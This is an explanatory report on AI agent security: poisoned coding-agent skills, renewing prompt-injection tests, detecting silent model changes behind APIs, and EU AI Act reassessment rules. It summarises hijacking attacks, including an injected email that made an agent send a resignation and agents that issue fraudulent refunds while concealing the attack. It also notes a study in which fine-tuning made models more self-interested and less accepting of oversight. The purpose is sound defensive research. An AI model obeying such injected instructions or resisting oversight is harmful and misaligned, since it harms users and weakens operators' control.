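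Scanners also missed a campaign against users of coding agents. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing fake copies of popular skills since July. Each contained a genuine, validly signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, and the updater loaded the attacker's file from the same folder. On 26 November, AIR Security still counted 487 public repositories with the malware. Both ThreatRoundup and Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* report that one malicious skill remained on Skills.sh after passing three security scans.

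ThreatRoundup links the misuse of the updater to an ATT&CK entry on hijacking how programs load libraries. That entry would still apply if the attacker changed the malicious file and so its hash. But to use the entry as a check, someone has to write a rule, such as an alert whenever an updater starts from a skill's folder, and test it on harmless skills first.

Entries can also be wrong. If a feed falsely listed the support agent's mail tool as malicious, an automatic block would stop every reply to customers. The retailer therefore needs a quick way to check an entry and to undo the block when the publisher revokes that entry. Blocking first and investigating afterwards is still sensible for a tool that can copy customers' emails, because a day without automatic replies does less harm than another 200 stolen emails.

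### Connecting feeds to certificates

A certifier could also use these matches to decide whether a certificate should remain valid. CertifAI, an EU-funded research project that ran from September 2023 to August 2026, worked on linking threat matches to certification. The project included DNV, a certification company, whose *CertifAI* describes the aim as an open software framework for continuous certification and recertification. The framework is for digital products with or without AI, and its own tools also use AI.

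The planned tools would do much of the work that the retailer's team did for postmark-mcp by helping a provider build a bill of materials, identify threats and match vulnerabilities to the product. Other tools build a security assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a product to evidence and reasons. If a piece of evidence becomes unreliable, the provider can trace which claims depend on it. On 26 September, the claim that the support agent's replies go only to the right customer would have lost its support, but the claim about the refund limit would not have been affected.

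CertifAI planned five trials in settings such as autonomous maritime drones, rail systems, wildfire sensors and smart grids, none of which is a language-model agent. DNV gives no results from the trials and no rule for when a match should suspend a certificate. Such a rule would probably have to require confirmed exposure, since a certifier that acted on every alarm from ClawHub's scanners would suspend more than half of the skills. DNV also raises a problem with its own role. If providers use AI to produce evidence and auditors use AI to assess it, the assessment of AI systems will itself depend on AI, which DNV considers a matter for further research.

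## Renewing prompt-injection tests as attacks change

A threat feed can identify a known malicious file by its hash, but a prompt injection is ordinary text that an attacker can keep rewording. Operators therefore have to try such attacks on an agent to find out whether it resists them. Testers usually start with a public suite, which is a fixed set of attacks used on every system. *PIArena* (2026), which presents a platform for such tests, criticises existing suites because their attacks do not adapt to the defence being tested.

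### Why a fixed suite loses value

Developers can see the attacks in a public test suite and often use these or similar attacks to build their defences. A good score may therefore show only that a defence stops the attacks its developers had in mind.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to the defences. Some attacks were written by people and others by programs that revised the wording based on earlier results. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had let through 2% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo test suite but let through 96% of the adapted ones.

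According to Nasr and colleagues, existing test suites are so small that defences easily overfit to them, and real attackers have no reason to stay within them. The 96% shows that the earlier 2% was poor evidence of resistance to new attacks. It is not a forecast of how often attacks succeed in practice, because the researchers had large computing budgets and their program had access to the confidence scores of the filters it was trying to evade, advantages that many real attackers lack.

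A fixed suite can also reward a useless defence. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites research showing that a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction from a third party, although most such instructions are harmless and helpful. A support agent with this defence would pass every injection test, but it would also ignore a courier's note asking it to tell the customer to collect a parcel by Friday. A good suite therefore includes harmless instructions that the agent should follow.

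Even if nobody tunes a defence to the suite, its score becomes less useful once attackers stop using the wordings it tests. This happened with the retailer's forty wordings from January.

### The agent-hijacking evaluation of January 2025

CAISI's advice to adapt tests to unknown weaknesses comes from an experiment it published in January 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The model was then among the best at resisting hijacking, and it resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor.

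The tests used AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich had developed. It simulates four settings where people might use an agent: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and, while working on it, reads material that contains instructions for a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

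CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of the workspace tasks, then tested them on held-out workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the environment an agent works in.

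CAISI also examined the effect of repeated attempts on five harmful tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The 80% figure therefore implies that some attacks almost always fail, however often an attacker repeats them. The average hides these differences and counts an innocuous email the same as a ransom demand, so CAISI recommends also reporting results for each task.

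### Results from 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, and newer models resist known attacks much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that at least one attack succeeded against every model. The competition's success rates are not comparable with the 81%, because they count every failed draft a participant tried.

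The competition also produced a fixed suite of 2,679 successful attacks, which has already lost much of its value. In the original paper, these attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the autumn, the success rate against recent Gemini models was below 1%. Some of this progress may be general, but some may only reflect familiarity with these attacks, because the organisers gave developers the attacks on their own models to help them improve.

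Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested seven models against an attacker built from cooperating AI agents. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, the attacker tried to make the target use a tool unrelated to its task. Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant target. It withstood the attack in all 100 scenarios when any of three weaker Gemini models played the attacker. When Argon also played the attacker, the target withstood 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and the full attack of up to 320 attempts in 66. None of the other six models withstood the full attack in more than 10 scenarios.

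| Target | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 11% | 81% |
| Meta SecAlign (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Kurakin and colleagues) | Below 1% (recent Gemini models) | 13% within 150 attempts, 34% within 320 |

The three rows come from different scenarios, so they do not measure progress from one model to the next. The Gemini row also combines two sets of scenarios. The adapted attacks on Gemini tried to trigger harmless actions, which a model may be less likely to refuse than an obvious theft. Google had also switched off the protections outside the model. In a smaller test with those protections on, a weaker attacker hijacked the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

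Argon withstood either all of the attacks or only two thirds of them, depending on who attacked and how often. A test that uses last year's model as the attacker can therefore become too easy even if the system under test has not changed.

### OpenAI's loop for its browser agent

A developer can also search continuously for new attacks and fix its product each time it finds one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for an agent that reads web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser.

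For the search, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act. The model then revises the injection and tries again. In one example, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

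Once the search finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it and uses the records to improve monitoring, the model's safety instructions and other safeguards. OpenAI had already released one retrained version to all Atlas users when it published the account in December 2025. It can also use attacks by outsiders in the same process.

OpenAI argues that its internal attacker has an advantage because outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning. The Google DeepMind experiments partly support this. When the attacker could read the target's reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 61% of the attacks instead of 73%, and Gemini 4 Argon withstood 92% instead of 100%. *GPT-Red* (2026) extends automated search and, as Kurakin and colleagues describe it, trains an attacker and a defender against each other.

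The account of Atlas does not mention regression tests between retraining and release. Retraining can change a model's behaviour well beyond the attack it is meant to stop, so a developer should at least rerun older attacks and a set of ordinary tasks. These tests would check whether the new version has become weaker against an old attack or too suspicious of harmless emails. OpenAI also gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer it made the agent.

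### Updating a defence from a few examples

Retraining an agent takes time, and an operator like the retailer usually cannot retrain its supplier's model. Updating a filter is quicker. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a defence can learn from one successful attack of each type. Its experiments concern jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so the results may not carry over to prompt injection.

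The researchers chose six jailbreak strategies and gave the defence one successful example of each. They used a language model to generate 1,000 attempted variations per strategy. They then compared five methods of updating the defence with these variations, testing each on three language models, including GPT-4o. The best method, retraining the filter that screens users' messages, reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same types by 99.6%. For modified versions of the strategies that the filter had not seen, the reduction was 93.6%.

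Without the generated variations, the best method let through an average of 12% of attacks, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. The method also refused few additional harmless requests, partly because the researchers had adjusted its threshold to keep refusals steady.

However, Peng and colleagues had chosen the modified attacks in advance and did not revise them to get past the updated filter. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to four other filters, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth. A quick update would probably stop people who copy a published attack, but a determined attacker may get past it.

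The method also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack, which can be difficult. In 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also met certain conditions, such as giving no sign of the attack. A support agent could issue a fraudulent refund and then send a polite reply about a delivery. The retailer would have to find the fraud in its payment log before it had an attack to learn from.

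### Versions and separate scores

Adding new attacks makes a test suite more useful but also changes the overall score. Suppose a company tests its agent with 200 attacks in January, and the agent fails two of the tests. In March the company adds 20 attacks that use a new technique, and the agent fails ten of them. The overall failure rate rises from 1% to 5.5%, although the system has not changed. In April the company retrains its filter, which improves it against the new attacks but weakens it elsewhere. The agent now fails two of the new tests and ten of the old ones, so the overall failure rate is still 5.5%.

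| | Suite version | Old tests failed | New tests failed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 2 of 200 (1%) | None in the suite | 1% |
| March, same system | 2 | 2 of 200 (1%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5.5% |
| April, new filter | 2 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5.5% |

The overall rate is misleading both times, because it suggests that the agent got worse between January and March and that nothing changed between March and April. Every result should therefore include the suite version and separate scores for old and new attacks. The old tests check for regressions, and the new ones measure resistance to current techniques. A score from only 20 tests is rough, though. If they are a random sample of such attacks, ten failures are compatible with a true failure rate between about 27% and 73%.

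*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. It suggests keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a live set based on recent vulnerabilities. The article is mostly about agents that do security work, but the same arrangement suits injection tests. When a company changes its test suite, it should run the old and new versions on the same build of the agent, so that any difference in scores comes from the tests or from chance.

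The company should also hide some of the new attacks from the engineers who repair the agent. If the repaired agent withstands only the attacks the engineers have seen, the repair is too narrow. Once the engineers have seen the hidden attacks, the company can add them to the old tests, and it will need new hidden attacks for the next round.

A suite's name is not enough to identify a test. *SecPO* (2026) uses version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo and tries adapted attacks on 80 pairs of a user task and a harmful task, none of them from the banking setting. *PIPETTE* (2026) uses version 1.2.2 and reserves its stronger attacks for 40 pairs on which fixed attacks had already hijacked an undefended model. Failure rates on those 40 will probably be higher than on a random selection. In CAISI's own version of AgentDojo, staff corrected faults in the scenarios and added harmful tasks such as running a program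 from an untrusted address.

A useful record also includes the number of attempts per attack, the model used as the attacker and the active filters. The number of attempts matters even for a fixed suite, because an attack that has worked once does not always work again on the same model, as Dziemian and colleagues found.

A small company cannot organise a competition with hundreds of participants, so it has to choose which published attacks to add. Attacks that have beaten resistant models are the best candidates. In the competition's follow-up tests, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, hopes to renew it every quarter, which is also how often AIUC-1 requires outside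 tests. Between renewals, a team could add new techniques from threat feeds.

### Following the attackers

One objection to renewing tests is that a tester can add a technique to a suite only after someone has invented it, so the update comes too late for the first victims. The cycle may also never end, since OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that experts call such risks "a feature not a bug".

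Automated search partly addresses this problem by letting developers find some attacks before criminals do. OpenAI says its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. Other people may still have known about them, and attackers can use capable models to run their own searches.

Shortening the exposure reduces harm even if attackers always move first. Suppose ten malicious tickets a day use a new technique and half of them succeed. The retailer suffers 450 successful attacks if it waits 90 days for the next quarterly test, but only ten if it adds the technique to its tests and repairs the filter within two days. The attackers can look for another technique, but that takes time and gives the retailer more chances to notice them.

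Rapid response works best when each failure does little damage. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate where a single output can cause substantial harm. The retailer can absorb ten wrong refunds of $100, but it cannot take back a customer's address once the agent has sent it to a stalker. For such cases, the retailer needs protection that does not depend on recognising the attack, such as a strict limit on which addresses the agent can look up.

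## Detecting changes to a model behind an API

An operator can retest after a model update only if it knows the model has changed. The retailer rents its model through an API, a remote software interface that takes text and returns the model's answer. The retailer cannot inspect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or the computers that run it. When the supplier updated the model in February without changing its name, the retailer could have noticed only by comparing new answers with old ones.

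### How a rented model changes

A provider can put a new model behind an existing name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records four such updates to "chat-latest", which points to the latest model in ChatGPT, between June and November. The entries do not describe how the model's behaviour changed, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

A provider can also cut costs by compressing a model, usually through quantization, which stores the weights with less precision and may slightly change the model's answers. Changes to the settings around a model can matter just as much. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt, because of rogue employees or a faulty update. It also cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers that year.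 Nobody detected these faults for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

Many companies host the same open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), but each company uses its own hardware and software. A model's answers may therefore change when a customer, or a gateway that forwards the customer's requests, switches hosts.

### What a pinned version guarantees

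Version pinning means requesting a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a general name. It protects the retailer from planned replacements, as long as the provider leaves the dated version unchanged. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that pinned versions suggest the model stays the same, but that customers have no practical way to verify this.

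The answers also depend on the software around the model. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the two models processed images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the retailer had tested the agent on photographs of damaged parcels on 23 September, it would have had to repeat the test after the fix.

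Providers' notice periods mainly concern retirement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Previews may get only about two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January, which seems to fall short of the six-month minimum, and it gave no reason. Its policy does not guarantee notice of every change to a model that stays in service. Pinning gives the retailer time to test a replacement, but the retailer still needs a way to detect other changes.

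### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both versions separately, so the change was not silent, but the results show how much an update can change a model's behavior.

| GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers correctly identified as prime or composite | 84% | 51% |
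| Programs that passed their tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered under a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 98% | 22% |

The results for code show why the choice of measure matters. In June GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, so the testing site rejected most of them. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the paper's first version, objected that the researchers had marked the model down for added text without checking whether the code was correct. In the later version, Chen and colleagues also tested the programs with the added text removed and found that the share of correct programs had risen.

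The response also criticised the test on prime numbers, because the first version of the paper used only primes. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". Neither was really checking for divisors. Chen and colleagues then tested equal numbers of primes and composites, and the March version still scored 84%. This may be because more than half of the composite numbers in their range are even and easy to recognise, whereas the critics had excluded numbers with small factors. The June version scored 51%, but it called almost 99% of the numbers composite, and always answering "composite" would have scored 50%.

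*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes a model's capability, or what it can do, from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt. Behaviour can change greatly while capability stays the same. This is a fair criticism of claims that GPT-4 had become less capable, and one of the researchers, James Zou, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. But the article also acknowledges that a change in behaviour alone can break a company's product if its software runs the model's code directly.

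The researchers also measured how much the answers vary without an update by running the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed. The repeat runs were needed to estimate how much of that 27% was ordinary randomness.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) provides a more recent example, comparing tests of ChatGPT-5 through the API in August and October 2025. In August the model showed about ten times as many negative behaviours, such as sycophancy, as positive ones, but in October the ratio was roughly reversed under the same model name. Different teams ran the two tests, which may have contributed to the difference, but they got similar results for the older GPT-4o.

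### Comparing two samples of answers

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for APIs. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference model, collects several answers to each prompt, and counts the positions at which pairs of answers contain the same character. The test then calculates

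distance = average match within the reference sample + average match within the API sample − 2 × average match between the samples.

Suppose two reference answers to the same prompt match in 20 positions on average, two API answers match in 22, and a reference answer and an API answer match in 18. The distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 18 = 6. If both samples came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To find out whether 6 is unusual, the tester can mix all the answers, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 1% of the random divisions give a distance of 6 or more, the difference is significant at the 1% level.

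In simulations at the 5% significance level, with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a mild form of compression. It could also detect extra training on computer code from a model's answers to Wikipedia prompts, so the prompts don't have to be about the subject of the change.

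Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They collected ten answers to each of 20 or 25 prompts, tested for differences at the 1% significance level and repeated each test ten times. An endpoint failed if it differed from Meta's published weights in at least half of the repetitions. It had to differ from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions, so that ordinary 16-bit hosting would not count as a failure. Eleven of the 31 failed. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce only about 0.3 failures among 31 faithful endpoints, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The stricter rules also made real differences harder to detect, so some of the 20 that passed may have differed too.

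One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that none of the providers learned of the research before publication.

If the supplier keeps its weights private, the retailer has no reference weights. It would have to save answers from January and compare later answers with them, which can reveal a later change but not whether the January model was the one the supplier advertised. *DiFR* (2025) describes another method, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, but the retailer couldn't use it without the weights because the tester has to run a reference model on its own computers.

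### Cheaper checks

Monitoring whole answers every hour is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues cut the cost by sending only the letter "x" and asking for a single token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. Before choosing a token, a model calculates a probability for every possible one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers average these logarithms over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. An unchanged model still gives slightly different values each time, partly because the provider processes each request alongside those of other customers, so this method also needs a statistical test. The method can detect a single step of extra training.

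Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues later developed a method that needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost tied in probability. At temperature zero, a model chooses its most probable token, so most prompts always get the same first token. When two tokens are nearly tied, tiny numerical differences determine which one the model picks, so the answer switches between them. A slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

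The researchers sample five such prompts 50 times each to establish a baseline, then send each prompt three times per check. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times with probability 1/4, so a single prompt would be a poor detector. If the answers are independent, all five prompts give such repeats in only about one in 1,000 checks of an unchanged model.

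| Method | What the API must return | Yearly cost of hourly checks | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Near-tied prompts | First token at temperature zero | $2.20 | 0.90 |

AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher change score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs use GPT-4.1 prices. The last row comes from the later paper, which tested more models, so its comparison with the other rows is approximate.

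Both methods found changes in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is modest evidence that its model versions stay fixed. The researchers also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so most of these findings remain unconfirmed.

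The later study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who specified the exact version would still have received the new model.

These methods may not work on the newest models. OpenAI does not let customers of GPT-6 Astra see token probabilities or set the temperature. Near-tied prompts also failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token. For such models, the retailer would have to compare whole answers or test the agent's behaviour directly. A dishonest provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and answer them with the old model, but it would risk being caught if other prompts gave different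 results.

### False alarms in repeated tests

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a single comparison. If the retailer runs it every day for 30 days and the results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Hourly tests with the same false-positive rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the hourly measurement was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

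One remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. Thirty daily tests at a level of 0.17% have a combined false-alarm rate of at most 5%. But each test then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm, and the retailer must decide in advance when to stop testing, which is awkward for an agent that may run for years.

Testing a growing sample after every answer causes a similar problem. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that an ordinary p-value is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who tests repeatedly and stops at the first significant result has many chances to get a false alarm. In an experiment in *Who Drifted* (2026), an ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed.

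### A test that can stop at any time

A sequential test keeps one running measure of evidence, which the tester can check after every trial. Suppose the retailer sends its agent a few malicious test tickets each day and considers a 1% failure rate acceptable but wants to know if the rate has risen to 3%. The evidence starts at 1. A failure is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so each failure multiplies the evidence by 3. Each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. After *n* trials with *k* failures,

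evidence = 3ᵏ × (0.97/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The retailer raises an alarm as soon as the evidence reaches 20.

| Failures in 100 trials | Evidence after trial 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 35 |

Five failures within 100 trials are therefore enough to set off the alarm. Four can also be enough if they come early. For example, after four failures in the first 60 trials, the evidence is about 26 and the alarm has already gone off.

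If the true failure rate is 1%, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The reason is that the evidence behaves like money in a fair game. On average, each trial multiplies it by

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1.

Suppose 1,000 retailers each start with $1 in a fair game and stop playing when they reach $20. Their expected total stays at $1,000, whatever stopping rule they use, so on average no more than 50 of them (5%) can reach $20. This result is called Ville's inequality. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule that setting the alarm at 1/α keeps the false-alarm probability below α.

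The drawback is a delay before the alarm. If the failure rate is 3% from the start, the alarm takes about 250 trials on average, or 25 days at ten tickets a day. If the rate is 20%, it takes fewer than 20 trials on average.

The guarantee depends on the 1% baseline being correct. If the agent's failure rate was 2% all along, the evidence tends to grow and will eventually trigger an alarm, even though nothing has changed. By the 3/*n* rule, January's 300 clean test tickets make 1% a reasonable upper limit, but only for attacks like those in the test. When the retailer adds a new kind of attack, it should start a separate count.

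A long run of good results also makes the test slow to react. After 500 trials with five failures, the evidence has fallen to about 0.01, and a rise to 3% would take around 600 more trials to detect. The usual solution is to reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The reset test reacts faster, but it will eventually raise a false alarm, so the 5% limit no longer applies. A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off as the central problem of monitoring after deployment.

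An operator can combine several such tests by averaging their evidence. If the retailer's tests on refunds, addresses and offensive replies stand at 50, 9.5 and 0.5, the average is 20 and the combined test raises an alarm. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* points out that the average is still valid even if the tests are related.

Many companies score the answers with a second language model, often through another API, and this judge can change as well. If it becomes stricter, the agent seems to get worse. *Who Drifted* proposes having the judge regularly score a fixed set of old answers that people have labelled. Since those answers never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge.

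### Whether a change matters for security

None of the cheap checks can show whether a change makes the model easier to attack. A 2023 update made GPT-4 much more resistant to one jailbreak but broke software that directly ran the code GPT-4 wrote. Chauvin and colleagues found one change that probably affected only how the provider converted tokens into text. They cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and they recommend investigating more closely when an alarm goes off.

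The size of a measured change is also, at best, a rough guide to how much performance has changed. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their programming accuracy, and found that distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) addresses this with a sequential test that scores a particular behaviour, such as harmful answers. The test limits the false-alarm rate and looks only for shifts larger than a tolerance the user sets. Someone still has to decide how large a shift is acceptable, as with any threshold in a security policy.

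For the retailer, an alarm should trigger the malicious test tickets, and the 300 from January may be too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% at the 5% level, it would need about 770 tickets on each version. A model-change check that costs a few dollars a year can therefore save money by showing when the expensive test is worth running. The retailer should still run the attack tests on a schedule to keep up with new attacks. (Drift in the customers' tickets needs its own measure, such as the PSI, since these checks always send the same prompts.)

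A single overall score can miss a change in a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful, and tested whether they complied with harmful requests, sought resources beyond their task and accepted human oversight. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but an overall score would have missed the change because it affected only some of the behaviours.

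One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice until that share reached 90%. Kaplan deliberately induced these changes and did not test prompt injection, so the results may not apply to an ordinary update of a commercial model. Still, they give the retailer a reason to test its agent with the reasoning setting it uses in practice, and to test again if someone lowers that setting to save money.

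The retailer could also list an alarm from a model-change check as a trigger, which would cover the silent updates that ETSI's rule on new models misses. The certificate should then depend on the security test results, because the alarm may mean only that the supplier has installed new hardware.

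## When the law requires a new assessment

A model-change check can show the retailer when to rerun its own tests. The law may also require a new assessment, depending on the kind of system, the kind of change and often what the provider wrote down beforehand. European and American rules differ most in who decides whether a change is large enough to require one.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

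The EU AI Act has its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems used for listed purposes in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. The retailer's support agent is probably in neither group, so none of its February changes would require a new assessment under these rules. A tool that ranks the retailer's job applicants would be high-risk.

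A provider must complete a conformity assessment before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and the system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification." Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the system needs a new assessment even if the current user keeps it and nobody sells it again.

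The Act's preamble seems to set a lower threshold for a new assessment than the definition does. The passage on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page treats a system as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under the definition, the change must actually affect compliance. A provider often cannot know this before testing, so under the preamble's wording it would need a new assessment whenever it was in doubt. The preamble is not binding, but courts use it to interpret the law.

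A new assessment may also not require repeating every test or involving an outside assessor. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, compares the Act with the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unchanged. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, only biometric systems among the listed purposes currently involve outside assessment bodies, so the provider of a hiring tool would assess the modified tool itself.

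### Updates to a hiring tool

In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification, unless the initial assessment anticipated them. Because the retailer made the changes, it would become the provider of the modified tool and have to assess it.

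Smaller changes are harder to classify.

| Change | Possible effect | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| HR uses the tool for all advertised jobs | It affects more people | Whether wider use within one listed purpose counts as a new purpose |
| HR retrains it on the past year's applications | Accuracy shifts between demographic groups | Whether the assessment covered retraining, and within what limits |
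| HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist | Whether the assessment covered these settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Predictions become more or less accurate | Whether the assessment covered a change of model |

Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples of changes that do and do not count. Schnurr recommends that routine updates generally should not count, but also suggests a check on the combined effect of successive updates. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition like this.

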